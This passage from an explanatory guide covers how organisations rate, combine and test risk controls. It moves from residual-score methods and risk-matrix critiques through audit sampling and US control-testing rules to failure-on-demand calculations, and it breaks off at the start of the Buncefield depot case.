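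Another option is to let the worst control decide the overall rating. OSFI, Canada's bank supervisor, uses a similar "weakest link" principle when it rates whole institutions. According to OSFI's *Summary report* on a review of its framework, the principle will stay, but supervisors will be able to give a better rating where the weakest link would misrepresent the risk. Control ratings need the same flexibility. The rule gives the right rating for the firewall, but a ward's alarm system shouldn't be rated "ineffective" because one of its four alarms has a flat battery.

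Paladin Risk rates the importance of each control separately, on a five-point scale, according to what would happen if the control were not fully effective. A control scores 3 if the likelihood or consequence of the risk would rise by one level, 4 if it would rise by two, and 5 if it would rise by three or more. A control that scores 1 has little or no effect and is probably unnecessary. The firewall would score much higher than the crisis plan on this scale, so the organisation would know to fix the firewall first.

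Some register software uses weights instead. iGrafx's product guide *Test control effectiveness* describes how the program combines the ratings of all the controls on a risk into one value, weighting key and non-key controls differently. Users can also open a table of the individual ratings, and the program warns them when one of the risk's categories has no control covering it.

The Institute of Operational Risk strongly recommends an overall rating as well as individual ones. Its overall rating records whether the risk is under-controlled, appropriately controlled or over-controlled. Identifying over-controlled risks lets an organisation remove controls it doesn't need. An average of the individual ratings would not reveal those controls.

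### From a rating to a residual score

In many organisations, people look at the controls and their ratings and then score the likelihood and consequence again. Others use a formula or a table to derive the residual score. Suppose a risk has an inherent likelihood of 4 and a consequence of 5, which gives a score of 20, and that the organisation's tolerance is 9. It has one control, which it considers good. Three common methods give these results:

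| Method | Working | Residual risk | Compared with a tolerance of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage reduction | 60% off 20 | 8 | Within tolerance |
| Lower the likelihood by two steps | 2 × 5 | 10 | Above tolerance |
| Lookup table | High inherent risk with strong controls | "Moderate or High" | Unclear until the organisation gives each band a range of scores |

The bands in the last row come from a grid for bank examiners in the US Federal Reserve's *Framework for Risk-Focused Supervision of Large Complex Institutions* (1997). The grid combines three levels of inherent risk with three levels of risk management. Four of its nine cells give two possible answers, so an examiner still has to use judgement.

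The percentage method requires someone to convert a grade into a number. The University of Cape Town's *Enterprise Risk Management Framework* rates "very good" controls at 90% or more, "good" ones at 70%, "satisfactory" ones at 50%, "weak" ones at 30% and "unsatisfactory" ones at 10%. The university says these percentages measure how effective managers perceive the controls to be, so a control that a manager considers "good" is recorded as 70% without anyone having counted anything.

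The university instead takes its residual scores from a grid, and they do not match the percentages. For a "good" control, the grid gives a residual score of 8 if the inherent risk is "high" and 10 if it is "extreme", whereas a 70% reduction from an inherent score of 20 would leave 6. With a tolerance of 9, a risk with an inherent score of 20 would be within tolerance if 20 counted as high, but above it if 20 counted as extreme.

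Software formulas can be just as ambiguous. HighBond's *Assessing controls*, a guide to another register program, gives the formula "Residual Risk = Inherent Risk – Control Effectiveness", which could mean subtracting a percentage of the inherent risk or a fixed number of points. A control that removes 60% of the inherent risk reduces a score of 20 to 8 and a score of 10 to 4. A control that always removes 12 points also reduces 20 to 8, but it reduces 10 to minus 2.

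A percentage also does not show whether a control reduced the likelihood of the risk or its consequence. A residual score of 8 could mean a likelihood of 2 and a consequence of 4, or the reverse, and a hospital would prepare for those differently. StartRisk's *Assessing control effectiveness* requires users of its software to rate each control's effect on likelihood and on consequence separately, which avoids this problem.

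A few registers do not calculate a reduction. A risk register from the Sri Lanka Treasury multiplies likelihood and consequence, each scored from 1 to 5, by a control score from 1 to 6. The product only makes sense if a higher control score means weaker controls. One row has scores of 3, 4 and 2, for a total of 24. A small risk with the worst possible controls (2 × 2 × 6) would also total 24, but would probably need a very different response. The maximum is 150, so these totals are not comparable with a tolerance set on a 25-point scale.

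### Adding a second control

Suppose the organisation adds a second control that, on its own, would also reduce the risk by 60%. The register could reasonably show anything from 0 to 8, depending on how the two controls fail.

Of 100 losses that would happen with no controls, the first control prevents 60 and leaves 40. If the second works just as often whether or not the first has failed, it prevents 60% of the remaining 40, which is 24, and leaves 16. The residual score is then 16% of 20, or 3.2.

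If the two controls always fail together, the second works only when the first has already prevented the loss, so the score stays at 8. Two alarm systems on the same power supply could fail together in a power cut, a problem that engineers call common-cause failure. If the second control instead works every time the first one fails, the two prevent all 100 losses and the score is 0.

Simple ways of combining the ratings do not account for these differences. Adding the two percentages gives an impossible reduction of 120%, while averaging them gives 60% and a score of 8, the same as for one control alone. Multiplying the shares of risk that each control leaves gives a score of 3.2, but this is valid only if the controls are independent.

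A register therefore needs to record what its controls share, such as a power supply, a supplier or a member of staff. The Australian Department of Finance's questions for deciding whether a control is critical include whether it is independent of other controls. The department also recommends testing related controls as a system, and gives the example of a car, whose safety depends on its brakes, airbags and stability control together.

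### The objection to arithmetic on ranks

These calculations treat the scores as quantities, but most registers use ordinal scales, which only rank things. The Institute of Operational Risk compares them with a sports league table, which shows which team is best but not how much better it is. A likelihood of 4 is higher than a likelihood of 2 but needn't be twice as high. On the drone scale, a drop of two steps usually means that about 99% of the risk has gone, whereas in the worked example a drop of two steps in likelihood only halves the score, from 20 to 10.

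The best-known critique of the grids that turn likelihood and severity into a risk level is Cox's mathematical analysis, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. It can give very different risks the same rating, and sometimes rates the smaller of two risks higher. Cox also argued that organisations can't use the matrix's categories to decide how to divide money between controls. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) collects further examples of illogical rankings and develops a fully quantitative tool in response.

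Cox's most serious claim is that a matrix can be worse than guessing when more severe events are rarer. Suppose frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, values above 0.5 count as high, and frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with a severity of 0.1 then has a frequency of 0.65. The matrix rates it as a medium risk because its frequency is high and its severity is low, although frequency times severity is only 0.065. A hazard with a severity of 0.35 has a frequency of 0.4. The matrix rates it as a low risk because both values are low, but their product is 0.14, more than twice that of the first hazard.

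Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested this on 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The more severe infections tended to be much rarer, with a correlation of −0.81. The matrix still put the real infections in a sensible order, with higher calculated risks for those rated medium than for those rated low. But calculated risks within the "low" category varied a thousandfold, from 0.003 to 3. The kind of error Cox described appeared only when the researchers added data points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that the problem was genuine but limited in practice, and that organisations should keep using matrices to inform decisions but not to determine them.

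This is somewhat reassuring, but it comes from one set of hazards, and the researchers judged the severity values themselves. Vatanpour and colleagues also point out that risk management itself makes serious events rarer. If so, the problem may be worse for residual scores than for inherent ones, because organisations tend to put their strongest controls on their most severe risks.

### The difficulty of imagining no controls

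A second objection is that the starting score is hard to estimate. Few risks exist without any controls, so the Institute of Operational Risk describes estimates of inherent risk as conceptual and liable to be too high or too low. To estimate the hospital's inherent fire risk, Anika would have to imagine the building without alarms or training. It is unclear whether she should also disregard the fire doors, the local fire brigade and the smoking ban. UCT asks its staff to assume that management has no "specific controls" in place, which leaves them to decide which measures are specific to the risk.

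The mistake carries over into any residual score calculated from the inherent score. If Anika had rated the inherent likelihood 5 instead of 4, the inherent score would be 25, and a 60% reduction would leave 10 instead of 8. The risk would be above tolerance, although the building and its controls had not changed. A high inherent score also makes the controls look more effective, since they appear to have removed more risk.

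The usual argument for inherent scores is that they show where controls matter most. An organisation should check the controls on a risk that would be severe without them, but it does not need a detailed assessment of a risk that would be trivial even without controls. UCT also uses inherent scores to help its internal auditors decide where to look. These uses justify recording a rough inherent score, but they are a weak reason to include it in a calculation.

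The Institute of Operational Risk finds residual risk easier to assess, because staff have experience of it and may have records of past losses. An organisation could therefore score residual risk directly and then estimate how far the score would rise if one control failed, as on Paladin Risk's importance scale. Staff would find it much easier to imagine the hospital without its alarms than without any protection.

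### Counting a control twice

A register can also count the same control more than once. Suppose Anika knows that the hospital has working alarms, so she gives fire a likelihood of 2 instead of 4. With a consequence of 5, the score is 10, which already includes the effect of the alarms. If the register treats 10 as the inherent score and takes off 60% for the same alarms, the residual score falls to 4. That is well within a tolerance of 9, whereas the step method, which counts the alarms once, gives 10, which is above it.

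This mistake is easy to make because organisations disagree about when to consider the controls. UNFPA tells its staff to take the control ratings into account when they score impact and likelihood. The Australian Department of Finance similarly treats the current level of a risk as already reflecting the controls. Both approaches are sound as long as nobody deducts for the controls again afterwards. The Federal Reserve instead tells examiners to ignore controls when they assess inherent risk, because the controls are factored in later using its grid.

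The same problem can arise when past incidents are used to estimate likelihood. If the hospital has had two small fires in ten years, that record shows how often fires happen with its present controls. Somebody who uses it to estimate the inherent likelihood has already counted the effect of the training. To avoid counting it twice, the register should state whether each score includes the effect of existing controls, and anyone who changes a score should check this before applying a rating to it.

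### Ratings as a way of setting priorities

Defenders of ratings often accept much of this criticism but say that ratings were never meant to be precise. Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner who also sets out Cox's objections, argues that matrices draw attention to the biggest risks and encourage robust discussion, which can be more useful than the rating itself. The Institute of Operational Risk similarly argues for assessing controls even though their effectiveness can be hard to measure, because organisations that discuss it openly should be better prepared than those that ignore it.

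For a useful discussion, the Institute of Operational Risk recommends workshops of about six to eight people, including the risk owner and the control owners. An independent observer attends and speaks only if the group seems to be rating a risk or control too high or too low. The institute advises against letting one person do the assessment, because owners may exaggerate or play down a risk to influence their budgets.

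The defence is convincing for some uses of a rating. A hospital with 50 risks has to decide which to address first, and a rough ranking is probably better than none. The Federal Reserve uses its grid in a similar way. The risk management ratings that go into it are mainly for planning examinations, and they have only three levels because finer distinctions would generally be inappropriate at that stage. But the defence does not justify telling a board that a risk is acceptable because it scores 8 and the tolerance is 9. A different method would have given 10, and holding a workshop does not correct for that difference.

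If the discussion is the most valuable part, the register should also record the reasons behind each rating, including any disagreement. In iGrafx's program, written assessments of a control are separate from its rating and do not affect the risk's score. A user with permission to edit a control can therefore raise its rating, and so lower the residual risk, without writing down why.

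## How are controls tested, by whom and how often?

A control test checks a control's design or operation and leaves evidence that others can examine. The tester may be the person who runs the control, a colleague or an outside auditor. The most detailed rules cover the financial reporting controls of companies listed in the United States, but the same basic steps apply to testing a smoke alarm.

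### One test from start to finish

Suppose Welcome Health has 400 smoke alarms and wants to test them. The tester starts by writing down what the alarms are for, which is the first step of the review the Australian Department of Finance recommends. The purpose determines what counts as evidence. A certificate might seem enough if the purpose is "to comply with fire regulations", but if it is "to warn staff early enough to move patients", the tester has to find out whether the night staff can hear the alarms.

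The next step is to choose the evidence, such as floor plans, the maintenance log and the alarms themselves. *A brief guide to assessing risks and controls*, from the accountancy body ACCA, suggests that internal auditors list the controls they would expect to find before looking at those that exist. A tester who began with the maintenance log would probably check only the alarms the hospital already had, but listing the expected controls first might lead them to include an alarm in the linen store.

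The tester then looks at the design. If the floor plans show no alarm in the linen store, the design has a gap, however well the other alarms work. ACCA's auditors test operation only if the design is sufficient, because otherwise they would be checking whether staff operate a control that doesn't reduce the risk. The hospital's gap affects only one room, so it makes sense to report it and test the other alarms.

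To test operation, the tester picks 25 alarms at random from the full list and sets off each one with test smoke. The maintenance log is also useful, but it is weaker evidence because it shows only that a technician recorded a test. ACCA makes a similar distinction for monthly reconciliations, in which staff compare two sets of records. An auditor can check that somebody signed off the reconciliation every month, and can also redo one to see whether it was accurate.

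Suppose 24 alarms sound and one does not. The tester should record which alarm failed, and why, before anyone repairs it. If the tester changed the battery, tried again and recorded 25 passes, the file would omit the failure. The cause matters because one flat battery may mean that every battery fitted on the same day is about to run out. ACCA advises recording enough detail for another person to repeat the test and reach the same conclusion.

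In the conclusion, the hospital compares the result with a standard it set beforehand. The standard in VMIA's specimen library is more than 90%, so the sample passes with 24 out of 25, or 96%. The written conclusion should also mention the linen store, because the percentage gives no information about it. The hospital then updates the rating in its register, plans any treatment and sets a date for the next test. The Australian Department of Finance suggests keeping a "control profile" that states how staff will test each part of a control, how often, and who will do it.

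### Three methods and two findings

NIST's *SP 800-53A Rev. 5* (2022) is the US government's main manual for assessing security and privacy controls. Ross and Pillitteri (2024), in *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information*, adapted its procedures for outside organisations that hold sensitive government information. Assessors have three methods:

- **Examine:** read, inspect or analyse something, such as a policy or a system's settings.
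- **Interview:** discuss it with the people involved.
- **Test:** exercise a mechanism or activity under specified conditions and compare what happens with what should happen.

Ross and Pillitteri illustrate the methods with privileged accounts, which give administrators special powers over a computer system. The assessor has to determine whether the organisation has defined who may hold these accounts, whether only those people hold them, and whether they have to use ordinary accounts for ordinary work. The assessor could examine the list of accounts, interview the administrators and test the software, perhaps by trying to change a security setting from an ordinary account. Each method can reveal problems that the others miss. For example, the list might include somebody who left last year, and the test might show that the software doesn't enforce its own settings.

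For each of these questions, the finding is either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". The second can mean that the assessor found a possible problem or had too little information to decide. This rule is cautious because a control gets no credit without evidence. But a reader who sees only the finding can't tell a control that failed from one whose records were missing, and the organisation would need to respond differently to each.

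In NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), the assessor makes a separate finding on each question about a control, so the result can show which part of the control is weak. When NIST published a draft of the manual, it wrote that control assessments are not about checklists or simple pass/fail results, although having only two possible findings for each question may look like pass/fail.

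The amount of work behind a "satisfied" finding can also vary widely, because assessors choose which methods and documents to use. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview*, which describes worked examples for an older edition, sets three levels of depth and coverage: basic, focused and comprehensive. At the basic level, an assessor checks a document for required content and obvious errors, while at the comprehensive level the assessor analyses it thoroughly and looks at a larger sample. A register that records the finding should therefore also record the level.

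### Financial reporting controls in the United States

Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the management of a listed company to assess its financial reporting controls every year. The external auditor of a larger company must also give a separate opinion on them. Auditors follow the PCAOB's *AS 2201*. An amended version takes effect on 15 December 2026, but the paragraphs on testing controls stay the same.

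The auditor starts with the accounts, asks what could go wrong in each, and selects the controls that address those errors. The auditor doesn't have to test every control, or one that duplicates another. KPMG's *Internal control over financial reporting* (2025), a handbook for company managers, describes a "risk and control matrix", which often records this work and links the risks in each account to the controls against them. The matrix is the closest equivalent to a risk register in this field.

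Auditors often begin with a walkthrough, in which they follow one transaction from its origin to the company's financial records, using the same documents and systems as the staff. For example, an auditor might follow one purchase from the order, through the invoice, approval and payment, to the ledger. At each important stage, the auditor asks staff what they are supposed to do, including how they handle exceptions. If nobody can say who approves payments when the manager is on holiday, the control's design is probably flawed.

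A walkthrough is usually enough to assess design. For operation, the standard ranks four kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest. Applied to a manager who is supposed to compare each invoice with the order, they would look like this:

1. Inquiry: ask the manager whether she makes the comparison.
2. Observation: watch her do it.
3. Inspection: look for her initials on past invoices.
4. Re-performance: compare those invoices with the orders again.

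Inquiry alone is not sufficient evidence that a control is effective. Observation is better, but people tend to be careful when an auditor is watching. A reviewer's initials on invoices are evidence from ordinary working days, but the reviewer could have initialled an invoice without reading it. Re-performing the check might reveal this.

Re-performance, unlike NIST's "test" method, normally uses cases that have already happened. If nobody has ever sent the company a forged invoice, its past invoices can't show whether the manager would notice one. A tester could find out by submitting a forged one. The Australian Department of Finance lists a similar method, "pressure testing", which examines fraud controls from a fraudster's point of view.

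An auditor also can't use error-free accounts as proof that a control works. PCAOB rules require a direct test. The payments may all have been correct because the suppliers sent accurate invoices, leaving no errors for the manager's check to catch. Similarly, ten years without a fire at the hospital would provide very little evidence that its alarms work.

### From an exception to a material weakness

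A control doesn't have to work every time for an auditor to consider it effective. When a test turns up an exception, the auditor decides whether it amounts to a deficiency and, if so, how serious the deficiency is:

| Grade | Meaning | Who the auditor tells in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | The control's design or operation does not let staff prevent or detect errors in time | Management |
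| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough for those who oversee financial reporting to know about | Management and the audit committee |
| Material weakness | There is a reasonable possibility that the controls will not prevent or detect a material error in the accounts in time | Management and the audit committee, and readers of the auditor's report |

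The grade depends on how likely the controls are to miss an error and how large the error could be, whether or not one has occurred. For example, if nobody checks large supplier payments for six months, this could be a material weakness even if every payment was correct. The auditor also considers whether another control would have caught a material error, and whether several smaller deficiencies together amount to a material weakness.

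Grades such as "material weakness" describe what could happen because of a fault in a control. The effectiveness scales in the previous section mostly leave this out, since a rating such as "partially effective" describes the control itself. An organisation could use both kinds of rating, because a badly run control over petty cash may matter less than a small flaw in the control over revenue.

The auditor must give an adverse opinion on a company's internal control if there is even one material weakness. A favourable opinion covers the system as a whole, so it doesn't mean that every control works. The auditor doesn't have to gather enough evidence for an opinion on each control or search for less serious deficiencies, and shouldn't report that there were none. A company that marked every control in its register "effective" on the basis of a favourable opinion would therefore be claiming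 more than its auditor had.

After a company fixes a weakness, the new control has to run long enough for an auditor to test it. Companies that don't want to wait for the next annual audit can ask for a separate report on whether the weakness still exists. The PCAOB's *AS 6115* covers these engagements, which are voluntary.

### What a clean sample proves

ACCA tells audit departments to set minimum sample sizes according to the number of transactions and how often the control runs. Neither ACCA nor AS 2201 gives specific figures. A control that runs once a year gives the tester only one case to examine, while one that runs hundreds of times a day might justify a sample of 25 or 60.

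A short calculation shows how much these samples prove. Suppose a control fails with probability p each time it runs. The chance that it works in all of n randomly chosen trials is (1 − p)^n. The 90% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p for which that chance is 10%, so

p = 1 − 0.1^(1/n)

| Trials with no failures | 90% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 4 | 43.8% |
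| 12 | 17.5% |
| 25 | 8.8% |
| 60 | 3.8% |
| 230 | 1.0% |

If a control failed 8.8% of the time, a tester who tried it 25 times would still have a one in ten chance of seeing no failures. A clean sample of 25 therefore can't rule out, with 90% confidence, a control that fails about once in every 11 or 12 uses. It is good evidence that the control fails less than half the time, but does little to show that failures are very rare.

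For larger samples, the bound is roughly 2.3 divided by the number of trials. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 2,300 trials without a failure, which is impractical for most manual controls.

One failure in 25 trials raises the bound to about 15%, so even though 24 alarms worked in the hospital's test, fewer than 90% of all its alarms could be working. To show with 90% confidence that at least 90% work, the tester would need 22 trials with no failures or 38 with one. The hospital should choose the sample size and the pass mark before the test, because the calculation no longer holds if the tester keeps adding alarms until the result looks good enough.

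If a company reconciles a pension account once a year and the auditor finds this year's reconciliation correct, the control worked every time it ran that year. But one correct result is very little evidence that the control will work next year, so the 90% bound for a single trial is reasonable even for an annual control. For such controls, the tester has to rely more on the control's design and on whether the person doing the work is competent.

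### When the calculation misleads

The formula assumes that every use of the control has the same chance of being selected and the same chance of failing, and that one failure does not make another more likely. If all 25 alarms tested were in a new wing, the result would be weak evidence about the alarms in the old one. If nobody checks invoices while the manager is away in August, a sample from the spring will not reveal it.

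The Australian Department of Finance suggests spot-checking every 100th document as one way to test quality. This is easy to organise, but staff who worked out the pattern could take extra care with those documents. AS 2201 requires auditors to vary their tests from year to year, partly to make the tests less predictable.

When a control is automated, it is usually better to test one example of each kind of transaction than many of the same kind, because a program normally treats identical inputs in the same way. Sixty tests with ordinary invoices may prove little more than one, and none would show how the program handles an invoice in a foreign currency. The tester then needs evidence that nobody has changed the program since the test, which is why AS 2201 treats automated controls as generally lower risk only if the controls over the computer systems are effective.

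Finally, the bound covers only failures that the tester can recognise. If the tester checks only whether the manager initialled each invoice, a clean sample puts an upper bound on the rate of missing initials, but not on the rate of wrong payments.

### How often to test

Engineers calculate test intervals for some safety equipment, but most organisations set theirs by judgement. The Australian Department of Finance suggests considering severity, risk appetite, recent changes and the "velocity" of a risk, or how quickly it could cause damage. A control against a risk that could cause damage within minutes may need more frequent checks than one against a slow decline, because there will be less time to repair the control.

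For an audit opinion dated 31 December, AS 2201 gives more weight to tests done close to that date and to tests spread over a longer period. An auditor who tests a control in September has to decide what further evidence is needed for the last three months, based on how strong the earlier evidence was and whether the control has changed.

The ANAO bases its reporting schedule on the rating of each risk:

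| Risk rating | Schedule |
|---|---|
| Extreme | Weekly reports to the risk owner on control effectiveness and any mitigation plan |
| High | Monthly reports to the executive board on control assurance or mitigation plans |
| Medium | Quarterly reports to the executive board |
| Low | Review once a year or after significant change |

Organisations may report on controls more often than they test them. A control owner could send the executive board twelve monthly reports based on one test from January, and the board might reasonably think each report contained new evidence. The ANAO's board also carries out a mid-year review, and its internal auditors review key controls in depth, but the published framework doesn't set a testing interval for individual controls. Control owners could prevent this confusion by giving the date of the latest test beside the rating in each report.

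A schedule based on risk ratings also has a weakness if the ratings already assume that the controls work. If a severe risk is rated low because everyone believes its main control is reliable, the organisation will review it only once a year, and a mistaken belief may last longer than it would for a risk rated high. The Australian Department of Finance avoids this by suggesting more frequent reviews where the *inherent* consequences are severe and the likelihood is high. Under AS 2201, auditors similarly disregard controls when they identify which accounts are significant enough to examine.

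### Checks that run continuously

Some controls leave digital records that software can check every day or even every few minutes. For example, a program could compare the list of administrators' accounts with the staff list each night and report any account belonging to someone who has left. It would check every account, so there would be no sampling error, and the organisation would learn of a fault within a day rather than at the next annual test. ACCA notes that analysing a whole data set can give more robust assurance than analysing a sample.

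The best-known example in government is probably FedRAMP, the programme through which US federal agencies approve cloud services. It has traditionally combined monthly scans for security flaws with an annual independent assessment. In March 2025 it announced a redesign, FedRAMP 20x, which began with a pilot for lower-risk services. Under the redesign, providers are meant to show much of their security through automated checks instead of long written descriptions.

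Automated checks work well for questions with a definite answer, such as whether a system encrypts its backups. They are much less useful for judging whether staff would follow the recovery plan in an emergency. They can also stop working without anyone noticing. If a nightly program that compares accounts with the staff list loses access to that list, it may report no problems, and a reader could conclude that all the accounts are in order. Someone therefore has to test the program itself, for instance by adding a false account and seeing whether the program reports it.

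### Who does the testing

Many organisations divide responsibility for controls into three "lines". The first is the control owner and other operational staff, the second is a separate risk or compliance team, and the third is internal audit. The Australian Department of Finance accepts tests from all three, as well as from peers in other organisations and, if there is serious concern, from regulators. External auditors work for a different firm, so they are further removed from the control owner than internal auditors are.

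Control owners know best how a control works and can check it often with little effort. Anika could press the test button on a few alarms every week. But she would also be judging her own work, and might be reluctant to report a fault that she should have prevented. A risk team has less personal stake and can compare results across departments, but may depend on the same managers for information. Internal auditors usually report to an audit committee as well as to management, so they are better placed to deliver bad news, though they still work for the organisation.

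Under US rules, an external auditor may use tests of controls by internal auditors or other company staff, depending on how competent and objective they are. The auditor should not use the work of anyone with low competence or low objectivity. The riskier the control, the more of the testing the auditor has to do personally. Managers also have to confirm in writing that they did not base their own assessment on the auditor's tests, since otherwise both opinions could rest on the same evidence.

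Independent testing can involve fees, and staff have to spend time explaining their work to outsiders. An outsider may also miss things that would be obvious to somebody who uses the control every day. Having outside auditors test every control would be wasteful for most organisations. A reasonable compromise is for control owners to run frequent checks, and for someone independent to repeat a sample of them and test the most important controls directly.

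### A proposal to reduce independent testing

On 19 May 2026, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, proposed that only companies with at least $2 billion of shares in public hands and five years of reporting to the SEC should need an external opinion on their controls. The requirement now generally starts at $75 million, according to Mondaq's *The SEC's Proposed Simplification Of Filer Status*. The proposal was not yet final when Seyfarth's *Less Is More?* (2026) described it in November.

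About 60% of the companies that now need an auditor's opinion on their controls would become exempt under the SEC's proposed rules, according to the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession. But all exempt companies, including those already exempt, would make up only about 6.5% of the market by value, as Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal* reports.

The SEC argues mainly that regulation is expensive and discourages companies from listing. The number of domestic companies reporting to it fell from 9,208 in 2009 to 5,466 in 2024, and it believes reporting requirements contributed to the fall. That may be right, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the fall was due to control testing, which is one requirement among many.

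Georgiev (2026), a law professor who supports simpler rules, objects that Congress gave newly listed companies a temporary exemption, whereas the proposal would make exemption the permanent default for about 81% of companies. In a letter published by the Center for Audit Quality (2026), audit committee members argue that an independent opinion on controls protects investors, especially as companies grow larger and more complex. The centre's members earn fees from this work, but audit committee members have less to gain because their companies pay those fees.

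According to White & Case's *The SEC's filer status proposal*, management would still have to assess the controls every year, and an independent firm would still audit the accounts. But at the newly exempt companies, no outside auditor would have to give an opinion on whether management's assessment was right.

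## Can a control's effectiveness be stated as a probability?

Engineers at chemical and energy plants routinely state a control's effectiveness as a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the control fails when it is needed. A valve with a PFD of 0.01 fails to close, on average, once in every 100 times it is needed. Unlike a grade such as "partially effective", a PFD can be multiplied by other probabilities and compared with a target.

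### Multiplying the layers

Many plants use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which the chemical company Dow and other firms developed in the 1990s with an industry body, the Center for Chemical Process Safety. The analyst chooses one accident, estimates how often each cause would start it, and multiplies that frequency by the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of each independent control, or "layer", that could stop it. If the resulting frequency is above the plant's target, the plant needs another layer or a better one.

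Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, works through the example of a petrol tank that overflows during a delivery from a ship. Chambers works for Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety. HSE does not endorse the figures, but they are typical of those that companies send it. The site takes 50 deliveries a year, and about once in 200 deliveries an operator lines up the wrong tank, which may already be full:

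| Step | Multiply by | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Operator lines up the wrong tank | – | 0.25 |
| The escaping vapour ignites after a delay | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The air is calm enough for a large cloud to form | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| The gauge's alarm, or the operator's response to it, fails | 0.1 | 0.0006 |
| A second operator's check of the level fails | 0.1 | 0.00006 |
| A separate automatic cut-off fails | 0.1 | 0.000006 |

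Four other causes could start the accident. One is a stuck gauge, for which the analyst gives the gauge's own alarm no credit because a stuck gauge can't trigger it. Together, the five causes would produce about 22 explosions per million years. The target is one in 10 million years because the explosion could affect the public, so the site needs an extra control with a PFD of 0.0046 or less.

Some analysts whose work Chambers has reviewed consider only one cause at a time. The worst single cause here would require an extra control with a PFD of 0.017, but a control that just met that figure would still leave the total at more than three times the target. A risk register that gives each cause its own row could mislead readers in the same way, because every row might be within tolerance when the sum is not.

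The international standard for automatic safety systems in these industries, IEC 61511, groups PFDs into safety integrity levels (SILs):

| Level | PFD | Reduction in accident frequency |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

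The extra control in the petrol example has to reach SIL 2. A SIL also determines how rigorously a company must design and run the system, so a favourable calculation is not enough. The gauge's alarm and the automatic cut-off in the example both fall outside the standard, so the analyst can't claim a PFD below 0.1 for either, even if a more detailed study supports a lower figure. The rule for drone flights is similar because weak evidence limits how much credit can be claimed for a good parachute.

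### How the test interval changes the number

Some faults are obvious at once. If a valve closes by itself, the flow stops and somebody comes to look. But a valve that has jammed open looks like any other open valve. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure, and it stays hidden until an emergency or a proof test, which is a periodic test of whether the control still works.

Suppose a device has dangerous undetected failures at a rate of λ per year, and staff test it every T years and immediately repair any fault. Just after a test, the chance that it has failed is zero. After t years it is about λt, as long as that number is small. The chance therefore climbs in a straight line from zero to λT just before the next test, and its average is half the final value:

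average PFD = λT / 2

HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* uses this formula and limits it to controls that are needed at most once a year and at most twice as often as they are tested. The formula wouldn't suit a car's brakes, which the driver uses all the time.

At 0.02 failures a year, annual tests give a PFD of 0.02 × 1 / 2, or 0.01. If a hazardous situation that needs the device arises every ten years, the accident frequency is 0.1 × 0.01:

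| Test interval | Average PFD | Accidents per year | One accident every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| 4 years | 0.04 | 0.004 | 250 years |

If a plant tests this device every four years instead of every year, the accident becomes four times as frequent, even though the equipment is the same. Just before a four-yearly test, the device has about an 8% chance of having failed. The plant's register might still show the same control with the same rating, and the device might have passed its last test. The "last tested date" in a control library therefore helps in estimating the chance that a control has failed.

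The formula also assumes that the test finds every dangerous fault, but many tests miss some. Suppose the annual test finds 80% of the faults and the other 20% stay hidden until a full overhaul every ten years. The first group contributes 0.016 × 1 / 2 = 0.008 and the second contributes 0.004 × 10 / 2 = 0.02. The PFD is then 0.028, almost three times the figure for a complete annual test.

### Two devices that fail together

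A plant can install two devices, either of which would be enough on its own. If they fail independently, the chance that both have failed t years after a test is (λt)², which averages (λT)² / 3 over the interval. With annual tests and 0.02 failures a year, that is about 0.00013. Squaring the PFD of one device would give 0.0001, which is slightly too low because the chance of having failed is highest for both devices at the same point, just before a test.

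In practice, some failures affect both devices. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, divide these into sudden shocks that disable both at once and stresses such as heat or vibration that gradually wear both out. A flood in a control room would be a shock. With a gradual stress, the devices may fail weeks apart, so a test in between could reveal the problem while one still works.

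Engineers often treat a fixed share of each device's failures as common to both, and call this share the beta factor. exida, a company that specialises in safety engineering, gives a simplified formula that adds the two kinds of failure together. If 10% of failures are shared, each device has 0.018 independent failures a year, and 0.002 failures a year disable both:

PFD = (0.018 × 1)² / 3 + (0.002 × 1) / 2 ≈ 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011

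This is about eight times the figure for independent devices, and nearly all of it comes from the shared failures. The second device makes the system about nine times as reliable as one device alone, compared with 75 times if the devices were independent. A third device of the same kind would help little. A second device of a different design would help more, as would testing the two devices six months apart, as long as staff who find one failed also check the other.

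The result therefore depends heavily on the beta factor, which is hard to estimate because shared failures are rare. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) bases its factors on about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six petroleum facilities. These data suggest higher factors than many data sources give, so plants that rely on those sources may be overestimating how much protection a second device adds.

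### A gauge and a switch at Buncefield

Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, had two controls against overfilling. An automatic gauge showed the fuel level on a screen and triggered three alarms as the tank filled. An independent switch, set higher than the alarms, was meant to sound its own alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines.

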